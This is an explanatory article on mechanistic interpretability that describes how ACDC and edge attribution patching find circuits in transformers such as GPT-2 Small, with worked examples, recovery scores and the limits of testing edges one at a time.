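# Automatic circuit discovery and edge attribution patching: how they find circuits, and how testing one edge at a time limits what they find

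## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to patch an edge?

Mechanistic interpretability examines a trained neural network's internal signals and weights, as well as its outputs, to learn how it computes those outputs. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small part of a network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) and edge attribution patching (EAP) are two algorithms that search for circuits in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Both evaluate the network's internal connections one at a time. ACDC replaces the signal on a connection and reruns the model, while EAP uses a gradient to estimate the effect of that replacement. Whether such a search can find a whole circuit depends on how far the connections act separately rather than together.

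The idea of a circuit comes from work on image models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to a programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which treated networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. For language models, the standard example is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model responsible for some behaviour, so using this definition requires first representing the model as a graph.

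### The model as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

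No layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each one computes something and adds the result. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, lightly simplified, layer $l$ updates the vector $x^l$ in two steps:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h \text{head}^{l,h}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Heads and MLPs "read" from it and "write" to it by linear projections. Because the stream is only a sum, the input to any head or MLP is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs before it. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term in the sum,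 even though six layers lie between them.

The nodes of the resulting computational graph are the heads, the MLPs, the embedding and the final logits. An edge runs from each node to every later node and represents one term in the later node's input. These terms add linearly, but the node processes their sum non-linearly. A normalisation step rescales the sum, then a head passes it through a softmax or an MLP passes it through a non-linear activation function. Two edges into the same node can therefore have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

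GPT-2 Small has 12 heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers. With the embedding and the logits, that makes 158 nodes and 12,403 pairs of nodes. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot feed each other, so 792 of those pairs have no edge, which leaves 11,611 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, used a finer graph. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from its input. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. The paper gave each of the three its own incoming edges, which triples the edges into heads and brings the count to 32,491. The published total is 32,923. The difference of 432 is three per head, which fits a count that includes the links from each head's own query, key and value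 to its output.

Because each edge joins two nodes, the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so a model with twice as many heads and MLPs has about four times as many edges. The number also depends on what counts as a node. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node, and a graph of single neurons would be orders of magnitude larger.

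### Two tasks

Most work on circuit discovery tests its methods on a few small behaviours, two of which recur throughout the literature. One is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model gets a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next token is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small averaged a logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and it ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. IOI is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the template varies along controlled dimensions, and the literature already describes circuits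 to compare against.

The second task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Because many answers are correct, Hanna and colleagues used a probability difference, which is the total probability on years after the start year minus the total on all other two-digit years. GPT-2 Small scored 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

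### From patching a node to patching an edge

Activation patching tests which parts of the model matter for a task by inserting an internal signal from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. One run uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and the other uses a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but does not elicit it. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single right answer, but its grammar is unchanged. For Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which removes the information about which end years are too early.

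Patching can only detect parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel paired with one about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the parts that distinguish the two leaders but misses those that identify the answer as a country, because both prompts need them equally. Similarly, in IOI, if the corrupted prompt keeps both names and only swaps who is giving the drink, patching traces the identity and position of the indirect object. If the corrupted prompt replaces all three names, patching detects every component the task depends on.

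Patching a node changes its output for all later nodes at once. If that damages the behaviour, the node matters, but the experiment does not show which route its effect takes. Patching an edge changes the signal for one receiving node only. For example, Hanna and colleagues patch the connection from the layer 10 MLP to the logits with the signal from the 1701 prompt, while the heads and MLP of layer 11 still receive the layer 10 MLP's ordinary output. Any change in the prediction then comes from the direct connection. The technique is usually called path patching, since it also works for longer routes through several nodes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

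The IOI paper uses the term slightly differently. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and did not treat the MLPs as separate nodes, so their "direct" path from one head to another includes any route through the MLPs in between. In a graph where MLPs are nodes, such a path consists of several edges, so the paper's results do not correspond one to one with single-edge effects.

Patching also requires choosing what replaces the original signal. Zero replacement sets it to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, and suggested that later nodes may rely on a signal's average value as a constant offset, which zeroing removes. Mean replacement inserts the signal's average over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes only the part that varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template, because an average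 over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name is repeated. Interchange replacement inserts the value from one specific corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues preferred it, arguing that zeros and averages push the model further from any state it could reach on real text.

### One edge, step by step

Take the edge from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) to the query of head 9.9. Head 9.9 is one of three that Wang and colleagues called Name Mover Heads: it attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output. Head 8.6 is an S-Inhibition Head, whose output steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name. To patch the edge between them by interchange:

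1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, with Alice, Bob and Charlie, and store the output of head 8.6.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, with Mary and John, store the output of head 8.6 again, and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the clean prompt once more. When the computation reaches the query of head 9.9, take the residual stream at that point, subtract the clean output of head 8.6 and add the corrupted one. The key and value of head 9.9 receive the unaltered stream, as does every other node.
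4. Let head 9.9 compute its attention with the altered query, and let the rest of the model run normally on the result.
5. Record the new logit difference. The change from step 2 is the single-edge effect for this pair of prompts, and its average over many pairs is the single-edge effect on the task.

Without the signal from head 8.6, head 9.9 should attend less reliably to Mary, and the logit difference should fall. Wang and colleagues ran a coarser version of this experiment, patching each earlier head's path into the queries of all the Name Movers together. The logit difference dropped significantly for four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers' attention shifted from Mary towards the first mention of John.

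Everything else in step 3 stays clean, including the three other S-Inhibition Heads, which carry related information to the same query. The number in step 5 measures only how much the output depends on this edge while all the others still work.

### Noising, denoising and the choice of metric

The procedure above is noising, because it puts a corrupted signal into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean signal into a corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Their toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because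 the neuron's clean output already includes the effect of everything upstream, but denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". ACDC is a noising method because it starts from the whole model on a clean prompt and corrupts edges.

The result of a patch also depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference for exploratory work, because heads and MLPs contribute to it almost additively. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference compares only two tokens, and any increase counts as an improvement, even if the patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit or removes a component that works against the right answer. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the correct name's logit, and patching either one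 raises the logit difference.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids a preferred direction. It compares the full model's probabilities $p$ with the patched model's probabilities $q$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so it penalises a patched model for doing the task better than the original model as well as for doing it worse. Its drawback is that it also responds to changes unrelated to the task. Conmy and colleagues still judged it the least flawed of the metrics they tried.

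### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching individual parts suggests which ones belong in a circuit. To test the finished circuit $C$, researchers disable everything outside it and run what is left. Wang and colleagues wrote $F(C)$ for the average logit difference of this reduced model, $F(M)$ for that of the full model $M$, and $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without a set of nodes $K$. They set three criteria for the circuit.

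A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Their circuit of 26 heads scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, keeping 87% of the performance. Such scores depend on the test. When Conmy and colleagues rewrote the circuit as edges and ran it on prompts from a single template, it kept 3.24 out of 4.11, or 79%.

Completeness asks that circuit and model stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

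$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and either one suffices for the task. A circuit with only the first is perfectly faithful. Remove the first from both sides, though, and the circuit is empty while the model still works, so the score is large.

The minimality criterion is meant to exclude unnecessary nodes. For every node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes such that the effect of removing $v$ after $K$, $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$, is large. This definition allows for nodes that matter only once others have been removed. In the model with two sub-circuits, no node matters on its own, but every node meets the criterion when $K$ is the other sub-circuit.

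Completeness takes far more compute to check than faithfulness because it involves testing subsets of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads, and searched greedily for the sets with the highest incompleteness scores. The first two checks found no problems, but the greedy search found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Their smaller baseline circuit, which left out backup heads and heads that oppose the answer, had a faithfulness error of only 0.1. This was better than the fuller circuit's, but random subsets were enough to show that the smaller circuit was less complete.

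### Circuits by hand

Before 2023 people found circuits by running patches, looking at the results and deciding what to patch next. Conmy and colleagues divide the work into three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choose the granularity of the graph, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. The third step took most of the work. For IOI, Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from every head to the logits, which identified the Name Movers. After examining what those heads attended to, they decided that the heads' queries mattered most, so they patched every head's path into the queries and found the S-Inhibition Heads. Two more rounds led back to heads that detect repeated tokens. Hanna and colleagues used the same approach for Greater-Than. They first patched the paths from 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, one at a time, then worked backwards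 through the MLPs of layers 11, 10, 9 and 8. For computational reasons they ran this search on 490 prompts rather than their full set of 10,000. Their circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance.

In each round, a person had to read a heatmap, judge which effects were large enough to follow, and guess what the heads behind them did. The search was also coarser than the resulting circuits may suggest. Conmy and colleagues later encoded the IOI circuit as 1,041 edges and the Greater-Than circuit as 262, largely by joining every member of one group of components to every member of the next, so most of those edges rest on a judgement about groups rather than a patch of the edge itself. For a third hand-made circuit, which completes Python documentation, the original researchers proposed specific edges but lacked the software to test them.

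Researchers working by hand could change their plan as they went. Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed copies of the Name Mover Heads, so they disabled all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the job, and the researchers added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit. They saw a similar pattern in the MLPs but did not pursue it. The model could still do the task when any one MLP after the first layer was disabled, but not when all of those MLPs were disabled together.

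## How does ACDC find a circuit?

ACDC automates the repeated patching that researchers had been doing by hand. The user supplies a computational graph $G$, a set of clean prompts $x_i$, a matching corrupted prompt $x_i'$ for each, and a threshold $\tau > 0$. The program starts from the whole graph, removes edges one at a time, and returns the subgraph $H$ that remains.

### The algorithm, line by line

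ACDC first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every node's output. To evaluate a subgraph $H$, it runs the model on the clean prompts, but makes each edge outside $H$ carry its source node's stored output. Edges in $H$ carry what their source nodes compute during this run. ACDC then calculates $D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)$, the KL divergence of the resulting next-token distribution from the full model's, averaged over the prompts.

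The main loop, which Conmy and colleagues set out as Algorithm 1 of their paper, runs as follows:

1. Set $H$ equal to $G$. No edge is patched yet, so the divergence is zero.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes after all the nodes it feeds.
3. Take the next node $v$ in this order.
4. Take the next parent $w$ of $v$, meaning a node with an edge into $v$.
5. Form $H_{\text{new}}$ by removing the edge $w \to v$ from $H$, which puts $w$'s corrupted signal on that edge.
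6. Run the model and check whether

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

7. If the inequality holds, replace $H$ with $H_{\text{new}}$, which removes the edge for good. Otherwise leave $H$ as it was.
8. Repeat from step 4 until $v$ has no untested parents, then from step 3 until no nodes are left, and return $H$.

When ACDC removes an edge, that edge stays patched for the rest of the run. Each later test therefore measures what one edge contributes in a model where all the previously removed edges are already corrupted. Only the tests before the first removal measure single-edge effects in the full model.

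ACDC works backwards from the output, which lets it remove whole branches of the graph. Once it has removed every edge leaving a node, the node can no longer affect the output, so each edge into it has an effect of exactly zero and ACDC removes those edges too. ACDC can also leave redundant edges. It may keep $w \to v$ and later remove all the edges into $w$, through several steps whose effects each fall below the threshold. Node $w$ then computes the same output as on the corrupted prompt, so the edge carries the same signal as if it were patched. Conmy and colleagues later deleted such edges from their IOI circuit, which does not change the computation.

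The threshold limits each step but not the total. If ACDC removes $n$ edges and $D_k$ is the divergence after the $k$-th removal, then

$$D_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (D_k - D_{k-1}) < n\tau$$

This bound is loose. In one run on the Python documentation task (Docstring), ACDC removed 1,119 edges at $\tau = 0.005$. The bound allowed a divergence of up to 5.6, but the actual divergence was 0.33. Many removals have almost no effect, and some bring the output closer to the full model's. ACDC always removes an edge if doing so lowers the divergence, because any negative change satisfies the inequality.

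Some later descriptions give the rule differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) write it as a limit on the total divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) < \tau$. Their results fit the original rule better. Their thresholds were all below 0.002, but their finished circuits had divergences between 0.21 and 0.71, at least a hundred times what a cap on the total would allow.

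### A worked example

An invented example model has five nodes: an input, two heads A and B in the same layer, an MLP called M, and an output. Every pair of nodes except A and B is joined by an edge, so the graph has nine edges. The input signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and both heads pass it on unchanged. M adds the signals it receives from A, from B and directly from the input, with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and caps the result at 1. On the clean prompt the sum is 1.8, so M sends 1 to the output.

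Suppose the KL divergence equals the shortfall in the signal from M, plus a small amount for each other node whose direct edge to the output is patched: 0.02 for B, 0.05 for A and 0.03 for the input. The threshold is 0.15, and ACDC visits B before A.

| Test | Edge | Divergence before | Divergence with edge patched | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M → output | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | keep |
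| 2 | B → output | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | remove |
| 3 | A → output | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | remove |
| 4 | input → output | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | remove |
| 5 | B → M | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | remove |
| 6 | A → M | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | keep |
| 7 | input → M | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | remove |
| 8 | input → B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | remove |
| 9 | input → A | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.90 | keep |

The circuit is a chain of three edges, from the input through A and M to the output. Its divergence is 0.20, which is above the threshold even though each removal increased the divergence by less than the threshold.

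Tests 5 and 6 show why it matters that removed edges stay patched. In the full model, patching any one of the three edges into M has an effect of 0.10 or less, because the other two keep the sum at or near the cap. If ACDC tested each edge separately in the full model and then removed all those that failed the threshold, it would remove all three, and M would receive no clean signal. ACDC avoids this because it removes B → M before it tests A → M. Patching A → M then lowers the sum from 1.3 to 0.4, so the edge easily passes the threshold and ACDC keeps it.

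If ACDC visits A before B, it makes the same decisions about the four edges into the output, but at M it tests the edge from A first. Patching A → M lowers the sum from 1.8 to 0.9 and raises the divergence by 0.10, so ACDC removes the edge. Patching B → M now raises the divergence by 0.50, and patching input → M raises it by 0.40, so ACDC keeps both. It then removes input → A, which no longer affects the output, and keeps input → B. This second circuit has four edges, and its divergence is again 0.20.

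Both runs used the same threshold, data and model, and differed only in the order of the two heads. The resulting circuits differ in size and share only one edge, M → output. Conmy and colleagues give a more extreme case, a toy model with two interchangeable inputs, of which ACDC keeps only one.

### How much the order matters in real models

Algorithm 1 fixes the order of the layers but not the order of heads within a layer, whose numbering is arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues let the user choose the order of parents. In most of their experiments, they went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. For induction, a task in which the model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, they got better results by going through the heads in increasing order. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language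 Models* (2024), which built on ACDC's code, also describes the order as significantly affecting performance.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results can vary by running ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 with a fixed threshold of 0.00398 and changing only the order of heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one. The circuits picked the correct name 91% of the time on average, so failed runs alone do not explain the variation. When they patched with zeros instead of corrupted signals, the circuits varied much more, with 302 edges appearing in every run and 6,951 in at least one.

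An edge's absence from an ACDC circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it, because testing the edges in another order might have kept it and dropped something else. *LAWFUL* (2026) addresses this problem in a separate greedy search over model components, which prunes in eight random orders and returns the smallest circuit. Trying several orders reduces the chance that an unlucky one determines the result, but the search still returns only one of several possible circuits.

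### Cost

Each test needs only one forward pass per batch of prompts, because ACDC reuses the divergence of the current $H$ from an earlier test. On GPT-2 Small, with separate edges into each head's query, key and value, a complete search takes about 33,000 forward passes if all the prompts fit in a single batch.

*SafeSeek* (2026) and Atkinson and Prakash's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024) both point out that the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of edges. It therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Of the Pythia language models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the 160-million-parameter model has 158 nodes and 11,467 edges, and the 410-million-parameter model has 410 nodes and 80,581 edges. The second model has 2.6 times as many nodes and needs 7 times as many tests, each of which also takes longer because the model is larger. The number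 of passes would grow exponentially only if ACDC checked every possible subgraph. In the five-node example, that would mean checking 512 subgraphs, whereas ACDC ran nine tests.

ACDC's run time depends heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues' main IOI run used 50 prompts, did not split heads into queries, keys and values, and took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Some runs that kept more than 10% of the edges took several hours. This is probably because a program can skip the edges into any node it has already cut off from the output, and a large circuit leaves fewer such nodes. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that ACDC took 39 minutes for GPT-2 Small and 2 hours 25 minutes for GPT-2 Medium on a modular arithmetic task.

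The same paper reports that ACDC ran out of memory on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. But Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different software library to extract 15 circuits with ACDC from a model of that size, so the memory failure was probably due to the implementation or the hardware. Time is the more basic constraint, as all their extractions across five models took about 736 GPU-hours.

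### Recovering known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC in 2023 by checking whether it could rediscover circuits that people had already found. Their best-known result is from the Greater-Than task, where ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and they included all five types of component that Hanna and colleagues had described. But the hand-made circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only 26% of it.

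A single run uses only one threshold, so to compare methods more broadly, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and drew a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of the hand-made circuit's edges that a method finds against the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing.

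"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with two older pruning methods, which it adapts to patch in corrupted signals. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which nodes to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the highest-ranked.

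| Metric and replacement signal | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, corrupted | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| KL divergence, corrupted | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence, corrupted | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Task metric, corrupted | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Task metric, corrupted | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
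| Task metric, corrupted | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

With KL divergence, ACDC had the highest score on all three tasks. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the other two methods choose nodes but are scored on every edge between the nodes they keep. But ACDC also scored highest when Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, with 0.880 on IOI against 0.842 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.668 for HISP.

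With the task's own metric, ACDC's score fell to 0.589 on IOI and 0.461 on Greater-Than, below the other two methods. A score under 0.5 means that the good result at one threshold did not extend to the rest of the range. It does not necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve with steps that assume the worst possible result in between. The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used this task metric.

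The drop probably occurs because a circuit can score higher on a task metric than the full model does. If the aim is a high logit difference, ACDC removes any edge whose removal raises it, however far the circuit has moved from the model's behaviour. In one early IOI run, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as edges were removed, sometimes below the full model's value and sometimes above it. KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction.

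In their course notes on these methods, Atkinson and Prakash consider the recovery results relatively poor. One of them argues that ACDC's main contribution was the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and scored against known circuits, more than the algorithm.

### Compiled models

For two of the tasks, Conmy and colleagues did not rely on circuits found by people. They used tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x, and its circuit has 10 edges. The other reverses a list, and its circuit has 15 edges.

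ACDC scored 0.679 on the first program and 0.200 on the second when it patched with corrupted signals. When it patched with zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero.

The choice of corrupted input partly explains why these circuits are hard to find. Some parts of these programs depend only on a token's position. If the corrupted prompt has the same positions, those parts send the same signal in both runs and ACDC removes them. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs, but ACDC still didn't recover the circuits well with corrupted signals. Replacing a signal with zeros removes it completely, whether or not it differs between prompts.

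The tracr results show that ACDC can find a correct circuit exactly, but only in tiny models and with zeros as the replacement signal. Zeros did worse on GPT-2, where ACDC's score with KL divergence dropped from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than.

### Negative heads

ACDC also tends to miss parts of a circuit that work against the correct answer. In IOI, these are heads 10.7 and 11.10. When the metric is the logit difference, patching either head improves the score, so ACDC always removes that head's edge to the output. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the change in score has the wrong sign. Conmy and colleagues did not recover these heads at any threshold with this metric.

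KL divergence should be better at detecting negative heads, since removing one makes the model too confident in the correct name, which moves its output away from the original. In practice the effect was small compared with the thresholds that give compact circuits. At $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified and none negative. The negative heads appeared at $\tau = 0.00398$, when the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that they had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

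The order in which ACDC removes edges can add to the problem. Suppose it has already removed some edges that support the correct name, so the reduced model is less confident in that name than the full model is. Removing a negative head then raises the correct name's logit, which reduces the divergence from the full model's output. ACDC therefore leaves the head out of the circuit, even though it is part of the mechanism.

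### Problems with hand-made circuits as ground truth

All the scores on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring measure how closely ACDC's circuit matches one that earlier researchers found by hand. The score therefore drops when ACDC finds an edge that matters but that they missed, or leaves out an edge that does nothing but that they included. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits probably contain errors of both kinds.

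Heimersheim and Janiak worked out the Docstring circuit by hand and included heads 0.2 and 0.4. ACDC left these heads out, and a closer look showed that they were not relevant on the Docstring prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* used a different method and also left them out. ACDC did include head 1.0, which was missing from the circuit Conmy and colleagues used as their reference. Heimersheim and Janiak had found that adding this head improved performance, and ACDC showed where it connects.

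Turning a written description of a circuit into a list of edges requires further choices. Hanna and colleagues' Greater-Than circuit includes connections from all earlier layers to the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These connections would have made up more than half of the encoded circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs. A different choice would have changed every method's score. The encoded IOI circuit has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the full model, so even a perfect match to it would leave some of the model's behaviour unexplained.

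Researchers also used patching to find these circuits, often with similar corrupted prompts. They and ACDC could therefore miss the same signal, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

In one of their 2023 experiments, Conmy and colleagues compared all three methods without using a reference circuit. They ran each method on induction in a two-layer model with 305 edges and measured how closely circuits of each size matched the full model. ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits with more than 20 edges. This test does not depend on earlier findings, but it measures only faithfulness and size, not completeness.

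### ACDC in 2025 and 2026

ACDC is now mainly a standard baseline for comparison. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses it to represent greedy search methods and adds a denoising version. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which traces circuits without patching, reports that its circuits overlap highly with those from ACDC and several other methods. A review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, lists ACDC among the field's tools. Critics usually complain that ACDC is slow. For instance, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) says it can rediscover known circuits but needs a lot of compute for larger models and datasets.

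Some researchers still choose ACDC for new work. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They chose ACDC because gradient-based methods rank edges independently and can return sets of edges that do not connect into a working circuit. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, kept 2–15%.

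They also treated ACDC's output more cautiously than the early work did. For each model and type of input, they ran the search three times on fresh samples of tokens. On average, the circuits from two of these runs shared 79% of their combined edges in the 70-million-parameter model, but only 38% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. When they tested the circuits on each other's inputs, they found no reliable evidence that the structural differences corresponded to different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that such a search returns one of a family of interchangeable circuits. They recommend running it several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their tests.

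## How does edge attribution patching score every edge at once, and how accurate are the scores?

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the results of all those tests from two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024), first released in October 2023, introduced EAP. The method extends attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation to activation patching that Neel Nanda had proposed earlier.

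### Deriving the score

Take an edge from node $u$ to node $v$. Its signal is a vector, with the value $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one. If the model runs on the clean prompt and no other edge changes, the metric $L$ is a function of this one signal. The single-edge effect is $L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}})$, and measuring it takes a forward pass. EAP approximates it with a first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value:

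$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) \approx L(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e = e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial e$ is the rate at which the metric changes as each component of the signal moves slightly away from its clean value. EAP assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the corrupted value. The last term is the attribution score.

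The input to $v$, written $x_v$, is the sum of the signals on all its incoming edges. A small change to one of those signals therefore changes $x_v$ by the same amount, and the gradient with respect to the edge equals the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$, the score becomes

$$s(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \, \nabla_{x_v} L$$

The first factor depends only on the sending node and the second only on the receiving node, so EAP can compute a vector for each node instead of running the model for each edge.

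### Why three passes are enough

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store every node's output again, and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric and store the gradient at every node's input.
4. For each edge, take the dot product of the sender's change in output and the receiver's gradient.

The backward pass is backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a network is trained. It works from the output towards the input and reuses the gradients of later nodes to compute those of earlier ones, so a single pass covers the whole network. GPT-2 Small has 157 nodes that send signals and 445 inputs that receive them, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. EAP computes all 32,491 edge scores from one vector for each of these, 602 in total, whereas ACDC needs about 33,000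 forward passes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) states that EAP and its variants need a small constant number of forward–backward passes.

For a small example, suppose signals have two components. Sender A's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, a change of (−2, 1). Sender B's output goes from (1, −1) to (2, 2), a change of (1, 3). The backward pass gives a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) at the input of receiver P and (0.1, 0.3) at the input of receiver Q. The score of A → P is then

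$$(-2)(0.5) + (1)(-0.2) = -1.2$$

The same calculation for the other three edges gives:

| Sender | Score into P | Score into Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.1 | 1.0 |

If the metric is the logit difference, EAP predicts that patching A → P lowers it by 1.2 and that patching B → Q raises it by 1.0.

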